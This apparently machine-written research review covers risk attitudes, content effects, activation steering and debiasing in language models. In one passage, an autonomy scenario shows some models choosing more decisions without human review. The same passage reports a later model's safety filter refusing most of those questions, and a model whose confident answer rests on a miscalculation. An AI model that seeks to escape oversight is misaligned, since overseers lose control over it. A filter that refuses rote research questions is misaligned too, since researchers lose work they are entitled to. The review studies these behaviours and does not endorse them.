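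By this standard, the two models that stayed neutral throughout gave the worst answers at high stakes, unless they were choosing for a very rich person or institution. Llama's neutrality in the stakes test also conflicts with its caution over the $400 gamble. The prompt in that test stated the expected value, which may have led Llama to use it.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude from this that a fund manager might test a model with a small sum, find it risk neutral, and then find it more cautious with the whole portfolio. That would be a problem for a manager who wanted risk neutrality, though one who wanted the caution most savers prefer might welcome it.

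The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. When the model was choosing for someone else, the prompt asked it to estimate what that person or AI system would prefer. These are some of the certainty equivalents for the gamble over 20 tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
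| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. This may be a good prediction of what people would choose, since people in experiments are usually risk averse. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no reliable difference between recipients. This is also defensible, because nothing in the prompt made the tokens useful, and there is no obvious reason to be cautious with useless tokens.

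That defence is weaker once each token is worth $10 to the person. Gemini's caution then increased by a further 0.67 tokens, while GPT-5.6's did not change. At most $200 is at stake. Under expected utility theory, that is too little to justify much caution for someone with ordinary savings, but many people would be cautious anyway. So the right answer depends on whether the model should serve the person's interests as the theory describes them or predict what the person would choose.

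Several models also became more cautious when tokens determined how many processor cores an AI system would receive, or how strongly its developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour. Across all the tests with added consequences, 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards caution. The prompts did not specify how many cores each token was worth. A model could reasonably have treated the first few extra cores as more useful than later ones, so these shifts don't necessarily mean that its attitude to risk changed.

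### Realistic stories

The 13 realistic stories covered pensions, crops, medicine, an AI system's resources and other subjects. Mikaelson and colleagues compared each model's choices in a story with its choices over a plain gamble with the same average and spread. They used a scale on which 0 is the worst outcome, 1 is the best and a risk-neutral model switches its choice at 0.5.

Most models treated most stories like plain gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro became clearly more cautious only in the pension story. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 stories. Its largest shift, 0.44, was in a story about its own autonomy.

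The study also gives each model a domain sensitivity score, which counts only cases where a model is risk averse in some domains and risk seeking in others. All nine models score 0. This is compatible with the results for Opus 5, because a model that is slightly cautious about crops and extremely cautious about its own autonomy still scores 0.

In the autonomy story, one set of rules lets the AI system make a fixed number of decisions in every hundred without human review. The other gives an even chance of 80 or 10 such decisions, an average of 45. In one answer, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch errors it would miss. Gemini and GPT-5.6 turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average of 45 was higher.

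Calling Opus 5's choice risk averse is misleading, because risk aversion means accepting a lower average amount of something good in return for certainty, and Opus 5 denied that more autonomy was good. If Opus 5 is right, the gamble's average of 45 is a reason to reject it. The story doesn't give the system the goal of maximising its autonomy, so Gemini and GPT-5.6 had to add that goal.

The medical story has a different fault. One drug gives patients 8.5 more years of life on average. With the other, half the patients live 15 more years and half live 2. The second drug is a gamble for a single patient, but the model is choosing a policy for all patients, and over a large group the average gain from that drug will also almost certainly be about 8.5 years. So the choice is about how equally to share the benefit, and a preference for the first drug could reflect a concern for fairness.

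Mikaelson and colleagues could not produce a profile for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, because it refused too many of the questions. It refused the autonomy story 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons. Such a large effect of order suggests that the wording triggered the filter, and that these refusals are weak evidence of the model's attitude to risk.

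### The pension case and when context should matter

In the pension story, the model manages the retirement savings of schoolteachers. One fund returns a fixed percentage every year for ten years. The other has an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Its average return is 7%, so Mikaelson and colleagues count a model as risk neutral if it switches between the funds when the fixed return is 7%.

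Equal average returns do not mean equal final wealth, because returns compound. Each dollar in the risky fund grows on average to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1.12^{10} + 1.02^{10}\right) \approx 2.16 \approx 1.08^{10}$$

A fund that is risk neutral about its final wealth should therefore reject any sure return below 8%. The table gives the sure return worth as much as the gamble under three ways of valuing final wealth $W$.

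| Utility of final wealth | Equivalent sure return |
|---|---|
| $W$ (risk neutral) | 8.0% |
| $\log W$ | 6.9% |
| $-1/W^2$ | 4.8% |

A model that switches at 7% is neutral by the study's measure but somewhat cautious about wealth. A model that takes a sure 5% is more cautious, though not absurdly so. Some models accounted for the compounding. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 replies that went beyond a simple average, 74 of them in this story, and most came from newer models.

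The story's largest omission is how much the pension fund owes. If the fund can pay its pensions with a 4% return, a sure 5% is enough, while the gamble has an even chance of leaving teachers short. If it needs 7%, it is like the team that is 15 points behind, because the sure 5% will fall short and the gamble has an even chance of succeeding.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave both arguments in different answers. In one, it chose a sure 5.5% because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. In another, it chose the gamble because pension funds usually assume returns of 6.5 to 7.5%, so a fixed 5% would almost guarantee a shortfall. Both answers are reasonable given the facts they assume, but nothing in the story supports those facts.

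When the sure return was 5%, Opus 5 again chose the gamble in some answers and the sure return in others. It defended the gamble by claiming that even a fund with a risk aversion of 10 would value it at about 5.9% a year. (On this standard scale, logarithmic utility is 1 and $-1/W^2$ is 3.) The correct figure over ten years is about 2.8% a year, well below the sure 5%. Opus 5 seems to have calculated the value of a single year's return. A long answer that discusses duties, inflation and the needs of retirees can therefore still rest on an arithmetic mistake.

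These cases make it hard to use closeness to expected value as a measure of rationality, because using it this way assumes that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. That assumption is reasonable for tokens with no use but poor for a pension fund, and in the autonomy story it is not clear that more is better.

The best argument for ignoring the story is that it makes a model more predictable. If a model treats every choice as a plain gamble, a company can test it on a few gambles and know roughly what it will do elsewhere. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that different attitudes to risk may suit different contexts, but point out that such variation makes a model's behaviour in tests a worse guide to its behaviour in use. Predictability is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses well.

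Opus 5's choices depend more on the story, but that does not clearly make it better. Its choices also changed with the order of the options, which should not matter, so some of its sensitivity to content may be instability of the same kind. In addition, its shifts were always towards caution, whereas a model that used the facts of each story should sometimes become less cautious.

Models' written reasons give some evidence about whether they overlook the story or consider it and set it aside. Mikaelson and colleagues compared seven recent models with older ones from the same families, and had two other models classify the replies. The older models could generally calculate expected values, and when they did not choose the higher average, the cause was rarely an arithmetic error. More often, they gave the story more weight than the numbers. Newer models did this less, and they were less likely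 to engage with the story when they chose the higher average. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that did not engage with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

A reply that leaves out the story doesn't prove that the model overlooked it, because written reasons can be incomplete. It would be more useful to know whether models that did discuss the story deliberately judged it irrelevant, but the two models that classified the replies agreed too rarely on this for Mikaelson and colleagues to report a result.

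Stating the missing fact and varying it would be a better test than reading the explanations. One version of the pension story could say that the fund needs 4% a year and another that it needs 7%, with the same two investments in both. If the sure return is 5%, a model that reasons correctly about the problem should take the sure return in the first version and gamble in the second. A model that only compares averages would gamble in both, and one that avoids risk whenever the word "pension" appears would take the sure return in both.

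## Evidence from inside the models and from their training data

A model's written reasons can leave out what produced its answer, so some researchers examine the model's internal numbers instead. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, every position in the text has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called its activations. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. If a model stores a concept in a simple way, moving the point in one direction should change the model's answers about that concept.

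### Directions for "valid" and "plausible"

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* finds a direction for "valid" in four steps:

1. Give the model many syllogisms and record the activations at one layer, at the last position before its answer.
2. Average the activations for the arguments the model called valid, and do the same for those it called invalid.
3. Subtract the "invalid" average from the "valid" one.
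4. Ask the questions again, adding this difference to the activations if the model had answered "invalid" and subtracting it if the model had answered "valid". Count how many answers flip.

A difference used in this way is called a steering vector. The study used the same method to find a direction for "plausible", using single statements such as "all evergreens are pines" that the model called true or false. Neither direction changed the answers in early layers, but in some late layers each flipped nearly all of them.

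The study then compared the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity was 0.53 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well, although the study's text gives 0.48 as the lower end. The direction for "valid" was much less similar (−0.17 to 0.13) to two control directions, one for whether a request is harmless and the other for whether one word names a broader category than another.

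In nine of the ten models, steering with one concept's direction in at least one layer also flipped more than three quarters of the answers about the other concept. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content-effect score (CE) was about 5.6 points higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

These results suggest that a model asked whether an argument is valid partly answers whether its conclusion is true. But activations just before an answer also carry information about the word the model is about to produce. "Valid" is much closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless", so some of the similarity may come from the answer words. Asking models to reply with arbitrary letters would help test this.

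The correlation with CE may also arise because a larger bias makes the two directions more similar. The study sorted arguments by the model's own answers, and a biased model calls more of the believable ones valid. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies imply that 67% of the test arguments it called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Averages based on such groups will differ in plausibility as well as validity.

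That can't explain all of the similarity, because the directions remained about as similar when models wrote out their reasoning and their bias almost disappeared. Similar directions are therefore not enough to produce a large content effect. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, its activations for many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". When it wrote out its reasoning, most lay far from the boundary, so a small shift due to plausibility would change fewer answers.

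### A circuit that completes syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry out an inference. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, as it completed arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct ending is C, and they measured how much more likely the model was to produce C than B.

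Kim and colleagues first broke each argument by changing the second B to another letter. They then restored the original activations one component at a time to see which brought back the preference for C. Most of the important components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Early heads push the model towards repeating the first premise and answering B. Other heads detect that B appears twice, and a head in a later layer suppresses B. Further heads then copy C to the end of the sentence. These heads reproduced the model's full performance on letters when the researchers replaced the output of all other heads with its average.

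The same circuit was necessary for arguments in words. With the other heads removed, it was enough when the premises were true (all men are humans, all humans are mortal) but not when a premise was false (all pilots are people, all people are blond). Kim and colleagues suggest that heads carrying beliefs about the world interfere with the reasoning. This result is weak evidence for that, because removing heads that only interfered should have improved performance. The removed heads may have been helping the model reason from false premises.

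Swapping the subject is a better test, because the choice between C and B should not depend on what A is. When the arguments used letters, changing the subject made no difference on average. When they used words, it turned a slight average preference for the correct ending into a preference for the wrong one, although the effect varied greatly between arguments. So associations with particular words affected the inference.

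The circuit is also far from a general test of validity. A model that suppresses whichever term appears twice would complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, even though that conclusion doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit only on valid forms of argument. They found similar patterns in several other models, all with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

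### Steering as a fix

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested a way to reduce the influence of plausibility on models' judgements of validity. It subtracted the average activation for all the plausibility questions from the average for all the validity questions, then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations while the model judged syllogisms. The content effect (CE) fell from 34.8 points to 7.2 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 4.3 in Qwen3-14B.

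Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the vector mainly spread the model's mistakes more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the study gives the same figure for that model's written reasoning, so one of the two may be a copying error. The best layer was also picked after comparing results from every layer, which favours a good outcome.

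Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their vector from the difference between activations that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut their measure of the content effect from 44 points to 6. It did not help two of the eight models when their prompts contained no examples. Steering one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems to work largely by making a model more likely to answer "valid" or "invalid".

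To help the two models that had not improved, Valentino and colleagues chose the direction separately for each argument. They found the stored training arguments with the most similar activations and pushed the model towards "valid" or "invalid", depending on which was correct for most of them. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 78% to 93%. The method in effect adds a second classifier that reads the model's activations and overrides its answer, but its success shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model was not using well.

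### Whether the fixes work on new content

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* used the same ten sets of terms, such as siameses, cats and felines, in the training and test arguments for its debiasing vector. The low CE therefore doesn't show that the vector would work on new content, such as arguments about medicine or insurance.

Valentino and colleagues tried their syllogism vectors on two other reasoning tests. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers has cases where formal logic and common sense lead to different conclusions.

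| Model | ProntoQA, before and after steering | Rulebreakers, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

Two of the six results improved, three got worse and one did not change. Both improvements were small and started close to 50%, the score expected from guessing on true-or-false questions. These results are poor evidence of transfer, and Rulebreakers may not be a fair test of it, because a vector that makes a model follow logical form more strictly could lower its score there.

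In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried earlier fixes, including this kind of steering, on framing effects in moral, medical, legal and family or workplace dilemmas. The fixes made the models more sensitive to framing. There is no obvious reason why steering a model away from relying on how believable a conclusion is would help it choose between two patients.

Their data also show why a study of framing needs a control for rewording. When one option's consequences sounded immediate and the other's distant, Llama 3.1 8B changed 79% of its medical decisions and 12% of its moral ones. But paraphrasing alone changed 42% of the medical decisions and 16% of the moral ones. In medicine, the timing of a benefit can also be a good reason to choose differently.

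### Whether biases share a direction

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for activation directions behind four groups of biases: errors of judgement such as anchoring, effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and a tendency to choose the first option. For each group, they compared activations on prompts that encouraged the bias with activations on prompts that discouraged it.

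A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart 98% of the time. It may have been detecting the instruction rather than the bias. Huang and colleagues had found this problem in an earlier version and made the prompts more alike, but the prompts still contained opposite advice.

Classifiers trained on one model performed at chance on the other, and the cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.01. Each network develops its own coordinates during training, so the hundredth number in Llama's activations has no connection to the hundredth in Qwen's. Even identical concepts could have a similarity near zero, so these results don't show that the models represent biases differently.

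Steering against these directions cut the bias score by 26 to 32%, and a direction from one group of biases worked about as well on another group. But random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did better by only 1.6%, so this is weak evidence of transfer. The most likely explanation is that a strong enough push in almost any direction disrupts whatever produces the biased answer. Such a push can also disrupt other abilities. Steering Qwen against errors of judgement lowered its average score on 25 other tests by 19 points.

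### Frequent tasks and frequent answers

Models may treat equivalent problems differently because their training data covered some versions much more than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it correctly answered 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The first formula is widespread on the internet because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, whereas the second has no common use.

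The frequency of the answer mattered as well. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, traces this pattern to the training task of predicting the next piece of text. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

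If a model decodes perfectly, how common an answer is makes no difference, because a wrong answer could not have produced the coded message. But if the model decodes imperfectly, the right answer might fit the message only ten times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is also a hundred times more common than the right one in ordinary text, the model will give it ten times the probability. In one case, GPT-4 decoded a message about something not planned from the beginning as a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

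Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but gaps reappeared when the tasks got harder. For example, it was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter. These models are now old, and it probably takes harder problems to reveal the same weakness in stronger ones.

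The frequency of answers can't directly explain why models misjudge syllogisms, because the answer is "valid" or "invalid" whatever the argument is about. Frequency could matter when a model writes out a conclusion, as in GPT-2's completions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* suggests that models misjudge validity because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so the training data contains few examples in which validity and truth don't go together. The study did not test this idea.

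### What models learn from documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that influenced individual answers from two Cohere models. For each of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data, they estimated how much more or less probable an answer would become if training gave that document slightly more weight.

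For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and 0%. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers often explained a method, for example through code that finds the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers.

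So the models seem to have learned procedures rather than memorized answers, at least for simple mathematics. The procedures were fairly specific, because a document's influence on one kind of problem mostly did not predict its influence on another. Ruis and colleagues changed the numbers in each problem but not its subject, so their study doesn't show whether the same documents would influence a model's answers to a slope problem about hospital admissions and one about points on a graph. They also note that the most important documents for reasoning may be outside their sample.

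If uneven practice causes content effects, early training on material without ordinary content might reduce them. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before language, code and mathematics, and found that this improved later learning in several areas. This evidence is indirect because a model can improve overall without closing the gaps between subjects.

Later training also matters, though probably less. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared the effects of pretraining, instruction data and random variation on 32 biases, and concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning then shifts them. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found almost the same syllogism circuit in GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on argumentative texts.

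### Recognising a famous experiment

Training data also include descriptions of the psychology experiments that researchers give to models. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the problem had its textbook content or invented content. One test was based on Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity, in which everyone else in the room gives the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The results for gpt-oss-120B were:

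| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong majority | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing effect, in percentage points | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring (1 = estimate follows the given number) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

Without the name, the textbook content produced almost no conformity or framing effect. When told it was in Asch's experiment, the model sometimes stated which line was correct and then followed the group anyway. It seems to have produced the behaviour it associated with the experiment. The framing effect was larger with invented content than with textbook content, so the model was not just repeating a textbook answer. However, Bose tested only one scenario of each kind.

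Llama 3.3 70B's answers looked more like recall of the specific experiment. When the prompt named the study and told the model that it valued group harmony, the model followed the majority 46% of the time with the original lines but only 4% with invented symbols. The symbols were harder for Llama models even without a group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The anchoring result can be explained without assuming that the model had memorized any experiment. The suggested number did not affect the model's answer when it had learned the real quantity. For invented quantities, the suggested number was the only information the model had, so using it was reasonable.

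### Four explanations compared

These studies suggest four explanations for why a model answers equivalent problems differently. More than one may apply to the same model.

| Explanation | What should predict the errors | What should reduce them | Closest human theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility leaks into the judgement | Whether the correct verdict conflicts with belief | Separating validity from truth | Belief and logic compete |
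| Uneven practice | How rarely training texts apply the procedure to that subject | Practice on the neglected subject | Memory of past cases, or learned schemas |
| Recognition of a known item | How closely the problem resembles a famous one | New wording, with no mention of the experiment | Participants who already know the experiment |
| Cues select a procedure | Which words suggest calculation, caution or another approach | Saying which procedure applies | Knowing a rule but not noticing that it applies |

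The evidence for leaking plausibility is strongest for syllogisms, because researchers can change a model's verdict by steering it with the plausibility direction. Leaking plausibility doesn't explain the clinic's choice between sure doses and a gamble, since neither option is a conclusion that could seem believable. Cues explain that choice better, and they are consistent with newer models often calculating expected value regardless of the story.

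If models rarely see valid arguments with false conclusions, it is hard to tell whether their errors come from too little practice with a subject or from letting a conclusion's plausibility affect how they judge the argument. A researcher could compare arguments about dogs that have false conclusions with arguments about obscure minerals that have true ones. Models should do better on the arguments about dogs if practice matters more, and on the valid arguments about minerals if plausibility matters more, provided they know that the conclusions about minerals are true.

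Models may resemble people with belief bias only in their behaviour. Written reasoning reduces the bias in models much as careful thought might in a person, but it leaves the directions for "valid" and "plausible" as closely aligned as before. People seem to register a conflict between logic and belief, but none of these studies looked for a similar sign of conflict in models. Kim and colleagues describe GPT-2's circuit as a kind of error correction, unlike a human expert's application of rules of inference.

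Models' better performance on rules about conduct is more informative about theories of human reasoning. A language model has no evolutionary history that could have given it Cosmides's procedure for catching cheats. If the advantage remains once the problems are properly matched, learning from text must be enough to produce it in a model, though people could have acquired theirs in another way.

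The parallel between people and models is probably closest for cues. Many people used the general's story to solve the tumour problem only after a hint. Similarly, Llama 3.2 3B's activations contained information about an argument's validity that its answers did not reflect. A wrong answer therefore does not show that a person or model lacked the information needed for the right one.

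## Training and prompting experiments: how far debiasing carries over to new content

A sentence in the prompt may be enough to make a model use information it already has, while further training could teach it something it lacks. Either fix can work on the problems its designers had in mind and fail on others, as steering vectors often do.

### Instructions in the prompt

Bini and colleagues found that instructions could make their twelve models' answers slightly more or less rational. They told the models, in a single sentence before the questions, to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Rational answers became 4.3 percentage points more common on questions about preferences and 3.3 points more common on questions about beliefs, though the increase for beliefs could more easily be due to chance. When the instruction was to act as an ordinary retail investor, rational answers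 about preferences became 3.9 points less common.

Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility from total wealth to three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, but it made no difference. They also tried a summary of prospect theory, followed by an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes. This reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and increased the share of human-like answers by about 20.

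Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra text overloaded the models. A more specific explanation is that the summary led the models to answer these questions as people usually do. Bose saw something similar when naming Asch's experiment made a model go along with a majority that was wrong. Testing the models with an equally long text about something else would help distinguish between the two explanations.

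*The Bias is in the Details* (2025), however, found that more detailed prompts improved resistance to bias by up to 14.9%, in tests of 45 models on 220 scenarios about eight biases. Both results could be right if details of the task help a model and a description of the error does not. Neither study compared these two kinds of added text.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, tried the same fixes in several fields. They added misleading sentences to questions with two possible answers, such as one saying that most people preferred a particular answer, which was always the wrong one. The finance questions asked whether a sentence from a meeting of the US central bank favoured tighter or looser policy, and the healthcare questions came from biomedical research. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over three tests with one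 misleading sentence each and a fourth with all three.

| Fix | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 32.3% |
| Request to think step by step | 61.5% | 49.6% |
| Warning about bias | 72.0% | 43.3% |
| Examples of biased and unbiased answers | 24.5% | 13.8% |
| Model rewrites the prompt once | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Model finds, analyses and rewrites biased sentences, repeatedly | 95.0% | 89.8% |

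With all three misleading sentences in the prompt, the warning raised accuracy from 19% to 50% in finance, but in healthcare GPT-4o gave the wrong answer every time, with or without the warning. The healthcare questions may have been harder, and other people's opinions may influence a model's answer more when that answer is less certain.

Rewriting the prompt worked in both subjects because it can remove the misleading sentence and leave the model with something close to the original question. This helps protect against known kinds of misleading text, but it doesn't show that the model weighs evidence any better.

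Some of the misleading sentences would also have deserved weight if they had been true. One said that 70% of the questions had option B as their answer, which is a base rate. Suppose the model's own reading of a question favours A over B by two to one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 2}{0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.46$$

so B is the better answer. Another sentence threatened severe punishment for wrongly choosing A and none for wrongly choosing B. Anyone who believed the threat would have good reason to choose B. Lyu and colleagues count both answers as biased.

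### Bayesian teaching: from flights to hotels and shopping

The clearest evidence that training in a norm of rationality can carry over to new content comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learns which one the traveller preferred. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The model has to work out from the traveller's choices which of 624 possible sets of preferences the traveller has.

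An ordinary program can solve this exactly with Bayes' rule. It starts by treating all possible preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. If a traveller picks a $750 non-stop flight over a $100 flight with two stops, the program rules out every set of preferences that would have led to the cheaper flight. Its recommendations are right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both one round and five, so seeing more of the traveller's choices did not improve its recommendations. Asking models to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds, did not help much. People who took the model's role improved from 39% to 47%.

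Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models to imitate the program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on recommendations that were always correct. Afterwards they tested all the models on two subjects absent from the training. One was hotels, which differed in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. The other was shopping for real products with long descriptions, where a customer might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. These were the accuracies after the last round:

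| Model | Training on flights | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian program | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian program | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
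| | Bayesian program | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training a model on the program's guesses works better than training it on the correct answers, even though the guesses are often wrong, probably because the guesses are less noisy. In the first round nobody can know which flight the traveller prefers, so the correct answer doesn't follow from anything the model has seen, while the program's guess does follow from the evidence. With enough examples, a model trained on correct answers should learn to make nearly the same guesses as the program, because those guesses are close to the best predictions available.

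The choice of teacher mattered less in some transfer tests. Qwen's accuracy at shopping rose by 23 points after training on correct answers and by 26 after Bayesian teaching. Most of its improvement may therefore have come from something simpler than Bayesian updating, such as learning to take the customer's feedback into account. Gemma gained 7 points from correct answers and 19 from Bayesian teaching, so imitating the Bayesian program seems to have helped it much more.

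Models trained directly on shopping still did better than those trained on flights. All three tasks require the model to infer what someone wants from earlier choices, so when Gemma applied what it had learned about prices and stops to fabrics and sizes, the content was new but the kind of reasoning was the same. The experiment does not show that Gemma would be better at interpreting a positive drug test, which also requires Bayes' rule.

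Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined what Gemma had learned about flights. The version trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When the imitating version disagreed with the program, it preferred the program's second choice to its third more strongly than the other version did.

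Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple classifiers to read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the models' activations. Both trained versions had such estimates in their middle layers, and the Bayesian version's were more accurate. The researchers then had the ordinary program make recommendations from each version's estimates. This showed that the Bayesian version was already choosing about as well as its estimates allowed, while the version trained on correct answers could have made better recommendations from its estimates than it did. This follow-up covered only flights, so it doesn't show whether Gemma forms similar estimates about hotels or shirts.

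### From sport to healthcare, but hardly to flights

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tried to teach probabilistic reasoning more broadly. They had a strong model write thousands of short scenarios and turn each into a probabilistic program, which specifies how likely various facts are and calculates what the evidence implies. In a sports scenario, for example, the task might be to estimate a player's strength on a scale from 0 to 100 from a few match results. They then trained small models to reproduce the probability that the program assigned to each possible answer.

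After training on sport alone, Llama 3 8B also made smaller errors about patients and treatments. Adding healthcare and general scenarios to the training reduced its errors further. The further gain on the healthcare test is not transfer, because the model had now trained on healthcare.

Besides Bayes' rule, the sport and healthcare scenarios shared the process that produced them, a format of three or four observations, and similar kinds of questions. The right answers also depended on assumptions in the programs, such as how much a player's form varies from match to match. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, made larger errors than Llama did without any training, which suggests that the test partly measures familiarity with those assumptions. But Llama's answers about sport also moved closer to people's judgements after training, so it had probably learned more than the programs' assumptions.

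Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained model on Qiu and colleagues' flight task. Its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%, while the copy of Llama trained to imitate the Bayesian program on flights reached 75%. Both tasks require updating beliefs, but learning to estimate a player's strength barely helped the model work out a traveller's preferences. The training did make the model less confident on flights, which narrowed the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 47 percentage points to 22.

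### From one misleading hint to others

Consistency training doesn't teach a norm of rationality. It trains a model to give the same answer to a question whether or not the prompt contains some irrelevant text. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version with three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its reasoning and answer.
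2. Add a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is B, with the option chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning and answer to the question with the hint.

An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know the right answer. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with only this kind of hint, then tested it on new sets of questions and on eight other sources of bias. For most of these biases, they measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it towards that answer. The middle column below shows results for a control model, which they fine-tuned on its own answers without any hints.

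| Source of bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Judging a bet by its outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Mistaken argument for one option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
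| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The control produced about a third of the average reduction in bias, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the hints. The rest is real transfer, and Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which biases it reduced.

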